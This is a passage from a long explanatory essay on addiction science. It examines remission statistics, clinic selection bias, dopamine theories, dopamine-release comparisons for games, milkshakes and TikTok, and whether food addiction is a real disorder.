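Another weakness is that the surveys rely on memory. Heilig and colleagues cite a study that asked people twice, five years apart, whether they had ever been dependent on alcohol. The answer should never change from yes to no. Among people recruited from treatment units, 90% of the women and 95% of the men who met the criteria the first time met them again. In a community sample, only about 30% of the women and 65% of the men did. Heilig and colleagues conclude that the criteria include many people who were never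 clearly addicted and whose "remission" therefore means little. Counting them probably inflates the recovery figures. But some people who changed their answer may have been addicted, recovered and forgotten how bad it was. Surveys would leave these people out, which would make recovery look rarer than it is.

People in remission may also relapse after the interview. Science News' *The addiction paradox* (2014) described a New Zealand study that followed about 1,000 people from birth. Of those who had recovered from alcohol dependence by age 32, 14% were drinking heavily again at 38. The researchers asked only about the past year, so they could have missed relapses in between.

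Heilig and colleagues can accept that most people recover, because they no longer treat a chronic, relapsing course as part of what makes addiction a disease, and people recover from many diseases. Wilson Compton, of the National Institute on Drug Abuse, similarly compared addiction to flu in comments to Science News, since flu usually passes without treatment but faster with it. Heilig and colleagues also note that close to 10% of people with alcohol dependence in the largest survey never remitted. About one American in eight had been dependent at some point, so that is more than 1% of the population.

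Leshner's model predicted that addiction would last, but the surveys found that it does not for most people who meet the criteria. The revised model in this reply still calls addiction a disease, but it is compatible with almost any recovery rate, so recovery rates can no longer count as evidence for or against it.

### Why clinics see the worst cases

Doctors who regard addiction as chronic are often describing their own patients accurately. Suppose 100 people become addicted every year, of whom 90 stay addicted for 2 years and 10 for 20 years. Once the numbers stabilize, there are 180 short-term cases (90 × 2) and 200 long-term cases (10 × 20) at any time. Long-term cases are therefore 10% of the people who become addicted but 53% of those who are addicted at any time (200 of 380).

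A clinic that treated a random selection of the 380 would therefore see mostly long-term cases, even if people with long addictions were no more likely than others to seek help. In this example, people who become addicted stay addicted for an average of 3.8 years. Among those addicted at a given moment, the average addiction lasts about 11.5 years in total.

The example does not require two kinds of addict. If everyone dependent on cocaine had the same 16% chance of quitting each year, dependence would last about six years on average, but among the people dependent on any given day, it would average nearly twice that from start to finish.

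Real clinics see a more extreme selection, because people with severe problems are more likely to seek treatment and those who recover on their own never do. The US National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism cites both reasons to explain why recovery rates are lower in clinical samples. Science News reported that more than 90% of 446 patients leaving Illinois treatment centers needed further treatment within four years. Many early studies recruited from prison hospitals, and in one of them more than 90% of the men had a prison record.

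The same selection affects brain research. *Changes in neurobiological markers of reactivity to alcohol-related stimuli in alcohol-dependent patients* favors the brain disease model, but its participants all had severe alcohol problems and had sought treatment, and it warns against applying the results to anyone else.

### Paying people to abstain

Contingency management rewards people for proof of abstinence, for instance with a voucher for each drug-free urine sample. Both sides accept that the treatment works. If addicted people were unable to abstain, a voucher should make no difference.

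Animals also respond to alternatives. Heilig and colleagues describe rats that had trained extensively to give themselves cocaine but readily gave it up when researchers offered a sweet solution instead. In a 1940 study, chimpanzees normally chose a banana over morphine, but chose morphine when they were dependent and in withdrawal.

Hyperbolic discounting offers one possible explanation for why a voucher can succeed where the prospect of losing a job or a marriage has failed. The woman deciding on Friday values drinking at 50 and a good Monday at 25, so any voucher worth more than 25 to her would keep her sober if she got it that evening. If she had to wait until Monday, it would need to be worth more than 100.

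Contingency management does not show what causes addiction. The chimpanzees' preferences depended on their physical state as well as on what the researchers offered. The success of vouchers also does not explain why some people keep using despite them, or why one person needs a voucher to stay sober when another with the same job and income does not. Heilig and colleagues accept this success as evidence against rigid compulsion, but deny that it is evidence against addiction being a brain disease, because the brain could make bad choices more likely without making good ones impossible.

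### Between disease and choice

The two sides are now closer than their slogans suggest. Heilig and colleagues call addiction "a disorder of choice preferences", and Heyman agrees that addicted people choose badly. They still disagree about whether a healthy brain could produce those choices.

In *Addiction and the Meaning of Disease*, the philosopher Hanna Pickard writes that she doesn't know whether addiction is a brain disease and suspects that it sometimes is. She separates this from the question of whether calling it one does any good. The label could reduce blame or bring in money for treatment even if it were false.

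The neuroscientist Marc Lewis accepts that addiction changes the brain but thinks the changes result from learning. In *Addiction and the Brain*, Lewis (2017) argues that they resemble the changes that occur whenever people repeatedly pursue a strongly desired goal, and he compares addiction to falling in love. Because a drug's reward is brief, the low that follows soon sends the person back for more, and the habit deepens quickly. *Testing and Refining Marc Lewis's Critique of the Brain Disease Model* objects that reinterpreting brain data can't settle whether addiction is a disease, because that depends partly on what people count as a disease. Lewis's account does show that differences between the brains of people with and without addiction are not, by themselves, evidence of disease.

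Blithikioti and colleagues think much of the dispute comes from two meanings of "brain disease". In the narrow sense, addiction would have to resemble Alzheimer's disease, with an identifiable brain fault that comes first and causes the symptoms, and nobody has found such a fault. In the broad sense, any mental disorder is a brain disease because all mental activity takes place in the brain. By that reasoning addiction qualifies, but so does the distress that follows a divorce, which is not a brain disease. They accuse Heilig and colleagues of falling back on the broad sense in calling neurobiology "an undeniable component of addiction".

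The criticism is fair, although the narrow sense may still apply to some cases. Blithikioti and colleagues themselves cite a 2022 study in which some smokers lost their addiction after a stroke, and the damage fell within a common brain network. This suggests that the network helps sustain smoking, but it doesn't show that the network was faulty before the stroke, since damage to a healthy circuit can also remove a desire.

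They add that dysfunction often depends on the setting. An employee who leaves a meeting to drink vodka appears to have a problem, but one who leaves to smoke may not. In *Addiction is Not a Brain Disease (and it Matters)* (2013), the philosopher Neil Levy allows that addiction may always involve a brain dysfunction, but holds that the dysfunction impairs people only in certain circumstances.

### How firmly a product could hold someone

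If Leshner's original model applied to a game or a food, the product would become harder to give up the longer a person used it, and most addicted users would need treatment to stop. Even most people who become dependent on cocaine do not fit that description. On the revised model, a minority of users could still remain addicted for decades while most quit without help, so a high recovery rate would not show that the product was safe for everyone. On Lewis's account, a deep habit can form around any reward that is brief and easy to repeat, but other habits can replace it.

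On the choice model, whether people keep using something depends on how soon the reward comes, how late the harms come, and what else they could be doing. A mild pleasure that is cheap, legal and always within reach, as snacks and phones are, could therefore keep people using it for longer than an intense one. Nicotine and cocaine fit this pattern, since it took about 26 years for half of dependent smokers to quit and about five for half of dependent cocaine users.

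But under the same model, people quit when the drawbacks become large enough to notice, and a harmless habit has few. Someone who has watched videos every evening for ten years may never have had much reason to stop.

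## What dopamine does and what it does not show

Popular explanations of why someone watches videos every evening focus on dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, and rarely on delays or alternatives. A like, a sweet or a short video supposedly delivers a "dopamine hit" that brings people back for more, as a drug would. According to the University of Michigan's *The Good Rush*, books, articles and social media posts blame cookie cravings and too much time on Instagram on the urge for this hit. Literary Hub's *A Complex Yet Crucial Chemical* describes remedies such as digital cleanses meant to restore "dopamine balance".

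RealClearInvestigations' *Addiction Fiction* (2025) argues that claims about dopamine may be the main reason people treat enthusiasm as a medical problem. It cites academic papers on addiction to dancing, fishing, milk tea and cats.

Rewards of all kinds release dopamine, so the popular story is right that the product does too. But experiments contradict its claim that dopamine produces pleasure. Its claim that the product releases about as much dopamine as a drug does relies on figures from methods that don't match. In the story, repeated releases also change the brain until the person cannot stop, but most of the evidence for lasting changes concerns drugs.

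### A signal that fades as rewards become expected

In the standard theory, dopamine neurons signal reward prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected:

δ = r − V

Here r is the reward received and V is the reward expected. The error δ is positive when the reward is larger than expected, zero when it is as expected and negative when it is smaller. The learner then adds a fraction α of the error to the expectation, so the new V is V + αδ.

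Suppose a phone chimes a few seconds before each message from a friend, and each message is worth 10. The owner expects nothing at first, and α is 0.5.

| Message | Expected | Received | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 | 10 | +10 |
| 2nd | 5 | 10 | +5 |
| 3rd | 7.5 | 10 | +2.5 |
| 4th | 8.75 | 10 | +1.25 |
| 10th | 9.98 | 10 | +0.02 |
| 11th chime, no message | 9.99 | 0 | −9.99 |

By the tenth message, the prediction error has almost vanished, although the owner enjoys the message as much as ever. The dopamine signal now comes with the chime, because the chime is unexpected and predicts a reward of 10. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) notes that dopamine neurons often respond more to learned cues for a reward than to the reward itself.

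An unpredictable reward keeps producing prediction errors. If half the videos in a feed are worth 10 and the rest are worth nothing, the viewer's expectation settles near 5, so each good video produces an error of +5 and each dull one an error of −5. This is the best theoretical reason to think that a feed could hold attention better than a predictable program, but the same reasoning applies to other activities with unpredictable rewards, such as fishing.

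Cocaine and amphetamine raise dopamine chemically, so they can produce a dopamine signal even when the user fully expects them. If the reward prediction error theory is right, a video can't do this, because it produces a signal only when it is better than the viewer expected.

### The dispute over prediction error

Some neuroscientists now doubt that dopamine signals prediction error at all. In a rival model called ANCCR, an animal that receives a reward looks back for what might have caused it. In this model, dopamine conveys a causal association, as *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* explains.

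In the usual prediction-error models, the dopamine response to a cue and the dip in dopamine when an expected reward doesn't arrive should develop together, because both depend on the same expectation. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reports that animals' response to the cue emerged after about 25 trials with a missing reward, while the dip took about 107. The paper acknowledges that a modified prediction-error model, in which animals learn the timing of a reward later than its connection with the cue, might fit these results. If the time between rewards affects how fast animals learn, as the title states, then screen rewards a few seconds apart may not train people faster than widely spaced ones.

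Another test concerns ramps, in which dopamine rises gradually as an animal approaches a reward. According to *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, the ramps depended on the interval between trials, not on the delay between cue and reward. Prediction-error models can produce ramps, but explaining why that interval matters requires an extra assumption.

Other evidence favors prediction error. Qian and colleagues gave extra rewards to animals that had learned that a cue predicted a reward. Extra rewards that came without warning weakened the learned association more than extra rewards that followed a different cue. A forward-looking model explains this easily, since unannounced rewards teach the animal to expect rewards even without a cue. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* argues that animals may treat the two cues as alike, which would protect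 the association. ANCCR could then account for the result, but this explanation would need evidence that the animals did treat the cues as alike.

The dispute is about how dopamine supports learning. Neither side's model treats dopamine as a measure of pleasure or of addiction.

### Wanting and liking

Kent Berridge's experiments on rats convinced him and Terry Robinson, both psychologists at the University of Michigan, that dopamine did not produce pleasure. In the 1980s they, like most of their colleagues, had believed that it did. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human infants do, so researchers can judge how much a rat enjoys a taste without making it work for food. Drugs that blocked dopamine did not change the lip-licking. Rats that had lost 98 to 99% of the dopamine in the relevant regions never voluntarily ate, drank or pursued any other reward,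 but they still licked their lips when researchers put a sweet solution in their mouths. When researchers stimulated the dopamine system, rats pursued food more eagerly without enjoying it more.

Human evidence is consistent with this. Parkinson's disease depletes dopamine, yet patients gave milkshakes normal pleasure ratings, even when they were apathetic about rewards in general. Robinson and Berridge use "wanting" for the motivational pull of a reward, which depends on dopamine, and "liking" for the pleasure it gives, which depends mainly on other brain chemicals.

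They used this distinction to explain addiction in 1993. According to their theory, called incentive sensitization, repeated and intermittent drug use makes some people's dopamine systems respond more and more strongly to the drug and to anything associated with it. The change can last for months or years after the person stops. Wanting grows while liking stays the same or declines, and the wanting surges when the person meets a cue, such as a place where they used to take the drug. This could explain why people relapse long after withdrawal has ended, even when they no longer enjoy the drug much.

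In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said both buttons delivered a placebo and often insisted they had tried them equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more. Robinson and Berridge interpret this as wanting without any conscious desire or pleasure.

Other addiction researchers emphasize a shortage of dopamine. Volkow and colleagues wrote in 2016 that addiction weakens dopamine release and dulls the brain's response to rewards, including the drug itself. Popular advice to restore a dopamine balance reflects a similar view. Robinson and Berridge object that the shortage account revives the old idea that dopamine causes pleasure. The two accounts may describe different moments, since a sensitized system need not be overactive all the time and overreacts mainly when cues appear.

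Robinson and Berridge apply their theory to only some drug users. They estimate that 25 to 40% of people who try heroin become addicted, and they think many people who use drugs heavily and later stop never became strongly sensitized.

The best evidence that dopamine can drive an uncontrolled activity comes from patients with Parkinson's disease, some of whom begin to gamble pathologically while taking drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors. *Increased striatal dopamine release in Parkinsonian patients with pathological gambling* (2009) found signs of greater dopamine release in such patients. A behavioral addiction can therefore involve the dopamine system even when the gambler takes no drug for pleasure. But these patients' medicine acts directly on that system, so their gambling does not show that a slot machine or a phone could by itself sensitize a healthy brain.

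### Where the percentages come from

Much of the popular argument rests on ranking food, activities and drugs by how much dopamine they release. Evolve Treatment, a treatment company, sets the normal level at 100% and lists food at 150%, video games at 175%, sex at 200%, cocaine at 450% and amphetamine at 1,000%. Sceptics use similar figures. The Conversation's *Debunking the 6 biggest myths about technology addiction* puts technology at 50 to 100% above normal, about the same as other enjoyable activities, and cocaine at 350% above normal, which equals Evolve's 450% of normal.

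The experiments behind figures like these measured different things in different species.

| Reward | Dopamine, with the normal level as 100% | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 137% | Probes in the brains of rats pressing a lever for food |
| Cocaine or amphetamine | About 500% | Probes in the brains of rats, with the drug injected at the same site |
| Video game | At least 200% | Scans of eight men, converted with a ratio from monkeys |

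The rat figures come from *Food reward and cocaine increase extracellular dopamine in the nucleus accumbens* (1988). The rats received cocaine by injection straight into the brain, which is far from how people take it. A different dose would also have given a different percentage. Graphs for sex also use animal data. Supercourse, a collection of teaching slides, shows animals' dopamine responses to food and sexual cues.

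The video game figure comes from *Evidence for striatal dopamine release during a video game* (Koepp, Gunn and colleagues, 1998). The study used positron emission tomography (PET) to track radioactive raclopride, which attaches to some of the same receptors as dopamine. When dopamine occupies more of these receptors, less raclopride can bind, and the scanner detects the difference.

In a study by Koepp and colleagues, eight men aged 36 to 46 played a video game for an hour, steering a tank around a battlefield to collect flags and destroy enemy tanks. They earned £7 for each level they completed. On another day they looked at a blank screen. Raclopride binding in the ventral striatum, a region involved in motivation, was on average 13% lower during the game, though individual results ranged from a 42% fall to an 8% rise. Studies of monkeys had suggested that each 1% fall in binding reflects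 at least an 8% rise in dopamine, so Koepp and colleagues concluded that dopamine had at least doubled (13 × 8 = 104%).

The design cannot show which aspect of playing the game raised dopamine. The men were also moving a hand, concentrating, learning a skill and earning money, and they did none of these in front of the blank screen. Binding fell most in the men who reached the highest levels, but they also earned the most. Less raclopride also reached the striatum during the game, though Koepp and colleagues found no correlation between that drop and the fall in binding.

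The researchers noted that the 13% fall was similar to the 16% fall others had found after an injection of amphetamine. *Internet and Gaming Addiction*, a review of brain imaging studies, called this "of immense significance" and concluded that gaming is biochemically comparable to taking a drug. The writer Douglas Rushkoff had already written in *The New Dope On Video Games* that games were like a dose of speed, apparently based on the same study. The psychologist Peter Gray argues in *The False Analogy Between Problematic Internet Use and Drug Addiction* that such claims seem scientific largely because of the results from these eight men.

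How games compare with amphetamine depends on how the dopamine increase is estimated. With the monkey ratio, a 16% fall after amphetamine means dopamine rose to about 230% of normal, close to the figure for the game. Evolve Treatment's chart lists amphetamine at 1,000%. An alarmed writer can therefore use two human scans to argue that games match amphetamine, and a sceptic can compare the game scan with the larger drug figure to argue that their effect is much smaller.

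Learning a movement can also lower raclopride binding. *Changes in Striatal Dopamine Release Associated with Human Motor-Skill Acquisition* found that binding in the right putamen, part of the striatum, was significantly lower while participants first practiced a new skill than after they had acquired it. It found no significant change in the other three regions analyzed. This result does not show that practicing a movement is like taking amphetamine.

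These scans can show that a group released more dopamine in one condition than in another. In the two decades after the tank-game study, researchers published about 150 papers using raclopride to study such changes in people, according to *Toward whole-brain dopamine movies*. But good conversations, meals and hobbies also release dopamine in people who are not addicted to them, so dopamine release is useless as a test for addiction. A diagnosis has to rest on impaired control and harm.

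### The milkshake study

If ultra-processed food acts on the brain like a drug, a scan that detects the effect of stimulants might also detect the effect of a milkshake. Darcey and colleagues (2025), in *Brain dopamine responses to ultra-processed milkshakes are highly variable*, tested this in 50 healthy young adults with body mass indexes from 20 (lean) to 45 (severely obese). They scanned each person after an overnight fast, gave them a vanilla milkshake high in fat and sugar, and began a second scan 30 minutes later. They had predicted that raclopride binding would fall.

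On average, binding did not change significantly after the milkshake (p = 0.62), either in the striatum as a whole or in any part of it. Responses varied widely between people, and neither body mass index (r = 0.08) nor body fat (r = 0.16) was a statistically significant predictor. Stimulant drugs typically reduce binding by about 10 to 20%, so the milkshake's average effect was probably much smaller.

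In exploratory analyses, people whose hunger fell more after the milkshake tended to release more dopamine (r = 0.39 among the 35 with complete hunger ratings). People who released more dopamine also tended to eat more cookies at a later buffet, although this correlation was clear only in some brain regions. The team ran many such comparisons, so a few would probably look significant by chance.

Everyone in the study had the fasting scan first and the milkshake scan second, and nobody had a second scan after water or a plain meal as a control. If dopamine tends to fall over a long morning in a laboratory, that fall could have hidden a real rise from the milkshake. Some of the variation between people may also be noise, because raclopride binding in the same person typically differs by about 6% between scans even with no intervention.

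Nicotine gives researchers who believe in food addiction a strong reply. It reduces raclopride binding by only about 5%, and some studies have detected no effect at all. Yet it is plainly addictive, so a small or undetectable dopamine release cannot show that a product is safe. Darcey and colleagues accept that the response to the milkshake may be closer to nicotine's than to cocaine's.

They can also point to timing, because a scan that starts half an hour after a drink misses the response to its taste. *Time-dependent assessment of stimulus-evoked regional dopamine release* describes a method that tracks raclopride minute by minute and found both immediate and delayed dopamine release in data from people given a milkshake. Darcey and colleagues think they would have caught a delayed response, because nutrients delivered to rodents' stomachs raise dopamine for hours. They also reanalyzed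 the first 30 minutes of each scan alone and found no meaningful difference, but this does not cover the half hour before the second scan began.

The study may also have looked for addiction in the wrong people, since the team excluded anyone with disordered eating and few of the remaining participants reported symptoms of food addiction. The team analyzed only the striatum. The Transmitter's *How the brain learns about the nutrient content of food* (2026) reports a newly described pathway in which specialized neurons trigger dopamine release in the left amygdala, linking flavors with nutrients. Such a pathway would help explain how people learn to prefer rich foods, but this kind of learning is not addiction.

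These replies leave open the possibility that food is addictive, but anyone who uses nicotine to explain away a small dopamine response can no longer argue that milkshakes are addictive because they release a lot of dopamine.

### Clicking for TikTok

In *Does social media use show established neurocognitive signatures of addiction?*, Gunschera, Mehrhof and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of addiction in what people would do to use an app. They registered their predictions before the experiments. If TikTok works like an addictive drug, people should want it unusually strongly, want it more than they like it, and keep wanting it after it becomes less enjoyable.

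Participants repeatedly chose whether to click a mouse fast, for up to 17 seconds at 90% of their top speed, to earn between two and five points. If they declined, they waited for the same length of time and got one point. The researchers told them that more points would buy more time on the app during a later break, though everyone in fact got the same amount. A model then estimated how each person decided:

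p(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + S))

S is the value of the offer, which rises with the points and falls with the effort. The term α is a general readiness to accept, whatever the offer, and Gunschera and colleagues used it as their measure of wanting. When S is zero, raising α from 0 to 1 raises the chance of accepting from 50% to 73%.

In the first experiment, 95 young adults worked for access to TikTok in one session and to Netflix in another. The second experiment compared 122 people who agreed with the statement "I feel addicted to TikTok" with 113 who disagreed. Both groups worked for access to the normal version of TikTok and to a dull version that was gray and silent.

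The results below are Bayes factors, which measure how many times better one hypothesis predicted the data than the other. Researchers usually treat values below 3 as weak evidence.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Wanting: TikTok or Netflix | 2.9 to 1 for no difference |
| Wanting: "addicted" group or others | 1.5 to 1 for no difference |
| Gap between wanting and liking: TikTok or Netflix | 145 to 1 for a difference, with a larger gap for TikTok |
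| Gap between wanting and liking: "addicted" group or others | 3.6 to 1 for no difference |
| Wanting: normal or dull TikTok | 6.6 to 1 for no difference |
| Drop in wanting for dull TikTok: "addicted" group or others | 1.1 to 1 for a difference, opposite to the prediction |

The one strong result was a larger gap between wanting and liking for TikTok than for Netflix. Incentive sensitization predicts that such a gap opens because wanting grows, but people liked TikTok less than Netflix and did not want it detectably more. None of the measures correlated with scores on the most widely used questionnaire for social media addiction. People who felt addicted enjoyed normal TikTok more than the others did, and lost more enjoyment when it was made gray and silent. Gunschera and colleagues suggest that these people may be unusually sensitive to the app's rewards, whereas many drug users feel dulled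 pleasure.

This is evidence against treating TikTok as a drug, but it is weaker than the paper's conclusion implies. The comparison of wanting between people who felt addicted and people who didn't is close to uninformative, at 1.5 to 1. The estimated difference was 0.16 standard deviations, apparently in the direction the addiction theory predicts, and the data are compatible with a difference of up to about 0.4. Equal wanting for TikTok and Netflix could also mean that both are hard to resist.

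Participants enjoyed the dull version of TikTok almost a full standard deviation less than the normal version, yet they were as ready to work for it. Either everyone, addicted or not, wanted the dull version just as much despite enjoying it less, or the measure of willingness to work does not respond much to how desirable the reward is. People may have accepted offers because clicking was less boring than waiting. Testing smokers on the same task, with cigarettes as the reward, could help settle this by showing whether the measure detects an undisputed addiction.

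The task may also have measured wanting at the wrong moment. Robinson and Berridge expect sensitized wanting to surge when a cue appears, but Gunschera and colleagues did not test reactions to cues. Someone who clicks no harder than average for five minutes of TikTok in an experiment might still be unable to ignore a notification.

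## Is food addiction a real disorder?

The milkshake scans found no clear average rise in dopamine, but the case for food addiction rests more on how people eat. Some people crave certain foods, repeatedly fail to give them up, and keep eating them while their health gets worse. Fletcher and Kenny (2018), in *Food addiction*, argue opposite sides of the question, yet both accept that the urge to eat can override a person's wish to eat less. They disagree about why it does. Four claims are at issue:

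- **A nutrient is addictive.** Sugar is the usual suspect.
- **Ultra-processed food is addictive.** The cause is the way manufacturers combine and concentrate ingredients, and no single ingredient has to be responsible.
- **Eating is addictive.** People become addicted to the behavior, as gamblers do, and the particular food matters less.
- **Some foods cause overeating without addiction.** People eat more of them than they need, but have not lost the ability to stop.

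These claims lead to different predictions. If sugar is addictive, honey should be too. If ultra-processing makes food addictive, a factory-made cake should be harder to resist than a home-made one with the same sugar and fat. If eating itself is addictive, someone with no cookies in the house should binge on bread. The claim that people overeat without being addicted could be true of most people, even if one of the other claims is true of a few.

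### From drug criteria to questions about eating

Most of the human evidence comes from the Yale Food Addiction Scale (YFAS). The psychologist Ashley Gearhardt and two colleagues published it in 2009, and a later version follows the 11 DSM-5 criteria for substance use disorder. The full questionnaire has 35 questions and a short form has 13, according to *The Growing Epidemic of Ultra Processed Food Addiction* (Unwin, 2024). The questions are about "certain foods" that the person has had trouble with in the past year, such as sweets, salty snacks and sugary drinks.

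| Criterion | Example with alcohol | Example with food |
|---|---|---|
| Taking more than intended | Planning two drinks and having six | Eating until one feels ill |
| Time spent | Losing a day to a hangover | Feeling sluggish for hours after overeating |
| Tolerance | Needing more drinks to get drunk | Enjoying the usual amount less than before |
| Withdrawal | Shaking and sweating after stopping | Feeling irritable or sad after cutting down |

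People answer most questions by saying how often something happens, and a criterion counts as met if the answer to any of its questions reaches a set frequency. Someone who meets two criteria and also reports significant distress or impairment scores as having food addiction. The original version, based on the previous edition of the DSM, required three symptoms as well as distress or impairment.

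*Social, clinical, and policy implications of ultra-processed food addiction* (2023) reports that the scale gives consistent results when people take it twice. This shows that the scale measures something stable, but that may not be addiction. Ziauddeen and Fletcher (2012) point out in *Is food addiction a valid and useful concept?* that a questionnaire cannot both measure a behavior and prove what causes it.

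Withdrawal is the hardest addiction criterion to apply to food. In one study of 81 people with binge-eating disorder, 54.9% reported withdrawal symptoms, although on the original scale they decided for themselves what counted as a symptom. Someone who feels irritable after cutting out cookies might be in withdrawal or might just be hungry.

The best-known estimate of the prevalence of food addiction among adults is about 14%. HMP Global Learning Network traces it to two systematic reviews that included 281 studies from 36 countries. *Ultra-processed food addiction* (LaFata, Allison and colleagues, 2024) presents it as the global prevalence, but it is the pooled share of study participants whose answers passed the threshold on a food addiction scale, and no clinician had diagnosed them. The result also depends heavily on who is sampled. When Hauck and colleagues gave the scale to a representative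 sample of about 1,000 Germans in 2017, 7.9% scored positive.

The University of Michigan IHPI, a health policy institute, reports that nearly half of Americans have at least one symptom of food addiction. With so many people close to the threshold, a small change in the scoring could also change the estimated prevalence substantially.

### Dieters, binge eaters and underweight people

Suppose a man who eats bread and sweets every day, and has no symptoms of food addiction, gives them up to lose weight. By the second week he craves them, breaks his resolution most evenings and is short-tempered with his family. He now has several symptoms, and if he is upset enough he will score positive for food addiction.

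Many eating disorder specialists attribute the symptoms of food addiction to dieting and weight loss. Thompson, Jacobs and Wiss (2025) disagree in *Abstinence-based treatment of comorbid eating disorders and ultra-processed food addiction*, but they describe the specialists' evidence that people who weigh less than they once did pay unusually close attention to high-calorie food and show hormonal changes that could produce these symptoms.

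Food addiction could still be real even if its symptoms appear mainly in people who diet. A smoker who has never tried to quit has no failed attempts or withdrawal, but can still be addicted. To test whether cravings come from dieting or addiction, researchers could remove ultra-processed food from people's diets without reducing their calories. If dieting causes the cravings, these people should have few.

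Binge-eating disorder is already a diagnosis. People who have it repeatedly eat large amounts without feeling able to stop, often when they aren't hungry, and feel disgusted or guilty afterwards. *Case management of ultra-processed food addiction* (Vasiliu, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which 55% of people with a clinical diagnosis of binge eating also scored positive for food addiction. Ziauddeen and Fletcher describe a study of 72 obese adults in which 72% of those with food addiction had binge-eating disorder, compared with 24% of the rest, though only 18 people had food addiction.

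Gearhardt replies that binge eating is too rare to account for most positive scores. The Hospitalist's *Hidden in Plain Sight* contrasts the 14% figure for food addiction with the roughly 1% of people who have binge-type eating disorders. If 55% of that 1% score positive, they make up 0.55% of the population, or about one in 25 of those who score positive. The percentages come from different samples, so this calculation is rough, but it shows that food addiction as the YFAS measures it cannot just be binge-eating disorder under another name.

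That leaves about 24 in 25 positive scores to explain. Gearhardt thinks many of the people with these scores have a serious problem that existing diagnoses miss. But the questionnaire may also pick up ordinary dieters and people with milder difficulties, and only interviews could show how many people are in each group.

Positive scores are especially hard to interpret in underweight people. In the German survey, 15.0% of them scored positive, almost as many as the 17.2% of obese people. Some may binge and then vomit or fast. Others may restrict their food so severely that eating two cookies feels like losing control, and their positive scores would then reflect excessive restraint. The scores are not necessarily wrong, since an addiction to food need not cause weight gain. But a clinician who relied on the score alone might tell an underweight patient to give up more foods.

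### The case for recognition

Gearhardt and colleagues argued in 2025 that psychiatrists should recognize addiction to ultra-processed food, or at least list it as a condition for further study. They first argue that some people's eating fits the DSM-5 criteria for substance use disorder. When researchers ask these people which foods cause them problems, they name pizza and ice cream, and hardly ever carrots or quinoa.

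Supporters of the food addiction concept mainly compare processed foods to cigarettes. Manufacturers turned tobacco into a product that delivers nicotine quickly and in high doses, with additives that improve the flavor. Food companies similarly isolate and concentrate sugars and fats, then add flavorings. Although people need food to survive, they don't need these products.

Gearhardt and colleagues also argue that no one needs to work out exactly which foods are addictive first. US regulators track nearly 17,000 tobacco products, which vary in how addictive they are, and a doctor can diagnose tobacco use disorder without knowing which one a patient smokes. This is a good answer to the complaint that the category is vague, but a weaker one to a sceptic who doubts that any food is addictive, because everyone already knew that tobacco products have nicotine in common.

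Kenny, the supporter in the 2018 debate, adds that drug addictions differ greatly from one another. People who use cocaine often binge and then abstain, whereas smokers take in nicotine steadily all day and never appear intoxicated. Experts once doubted that smoking was more than a habit. An eating disorder could therefore differ from both and still be an addiction, although this reasoning makes it hard to say what would not count as one.

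### How 37 of 40 experts came to agree

In 2021, the World Health Organization rejected an application to recognize food addiction, partly because the idea was contentious. Some of the applicants then set out to show that experts agreed. *Toward consensus* (Unwin, Giaever and colleagues, 2025) describes how four facilitators, all food addiction professionals, held 21 online workshops with small groups of clinicians, researchers and others between May 2023 and April 2024. The facilitators summarized what each group agreed on and revised the summary until nearly everyone accepted it. By the end, 37 of the 40 participants agreed that ultra-processed food addiction exists and is a substance use disorder.

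The facilitators chose people with long experience of work on food addiction, and found more through those people's contacts. They excluded anyone who worked in the food or pharmaceutical industry. They invited 51 people, and 11 declined. Unwin and colleagues acknowledge that recruiting in this way may have left out divergent opinions. The facilitators first asked participants what the disorder should be called.

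The result therefore shows that people who work on food addiction largely agree, which is useful to know because the field has used half a dozen names for its subject. It is weak evidence of what psychiatrists or addiction researchers in general think. Two of the three dissenters thought the disorder was mainly behavioral, so even in this group a few people preferred eating addiction to food addiction. The third objected to the name.

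The agreed definition of food addiction describes it as "a chronic disease", wording adapted from the American Society of Addiction Medicine's definition of addiction. But large surveys found that most people who become dependent on cocaine or alcohol eventually recover, and nobody has comparable data on how long food addiction lasts.

### No known addictive agent

The main critics, Hisham Ziauddeen, Paul Fletcher and Margaret Westwater, have worked together at Cambridge. They object that supporters class food addiction with drug addictions but have not identified the addictive substance in food. Jônatas Oliveira makes the same point in *What Big Food really doesn’t want you to know about ultra-processed snacks* (Ong, 2026), saying that researchers have identified no specific molecule in food comparable to nicotine or ethanol.

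Supporters usually answer that the combination of fat and refined carbohydrate is responsible. Kenny cites the 2018 snack auction, but higher bids are not evidence of addiction.

The category of ultra-processed food does not identify an addictive agent either. The usual classification, NOVA, depends largely on industrial ingredients. Klatt (2026) objects in *Paracelsus Weeps* that a single additive can put a food in the category regardless of the dose, so cheese-flavored corn chips with a preservative count as ultra-processed while most plain ones do not. The US government published its first definition on December 2, 2026, but Klatt thinks many of the same problems remain. Thompson and colleagues note that cheese, nuts and bacon rank fairly high among the foods people find addictive. Cheese and nuts contain little sugar and need not be ultra-processed, which makes it hard to blame either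 sugar or processing alone.

The missing chemical agent is a strong objection to the consensus group's claim that food addiction is a substance use disorder, but a weak objection to the idea of eating addiction. Both manuals recognize gambling disorder, although gambling has no chemical agent. A person who cannot control their eating could likewise have a disorder even if no food acts as a drug.

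Fletcher also thinks the evidence from human brains has weakened. Supporters still cite a 2001 study that found fewer dopamine receptors in severely obese people, as researchers had found in drug users, but several later studies did not find the difference. Large genetic studies also suggest that the common variants that raise the risk of substance use mostly differ from those that raise the risk of obesity. This evidence counts against treating obesity as an addiction, which few supporters now do, but is less relevant to the minority who score positive on the YFAS.

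### Rats on a sugar schedule

Researchers have tested sugar most thoroughly, in rats. Nicole Avena, Bart Hoebel and their colleagues at Princeton gave rats no food for 12 hours a day, then both ordinary chow and a sugar solution about as sweet as a soft drink for the other 12. After three or four weeks, the rats binged when they got the sugar. A drug that blocks opioid receptors made their teeth chatter and their paws tremble, as it does in rats dependent on opiates. The sugar-fed rats also reacted more strongly to amphetamine.

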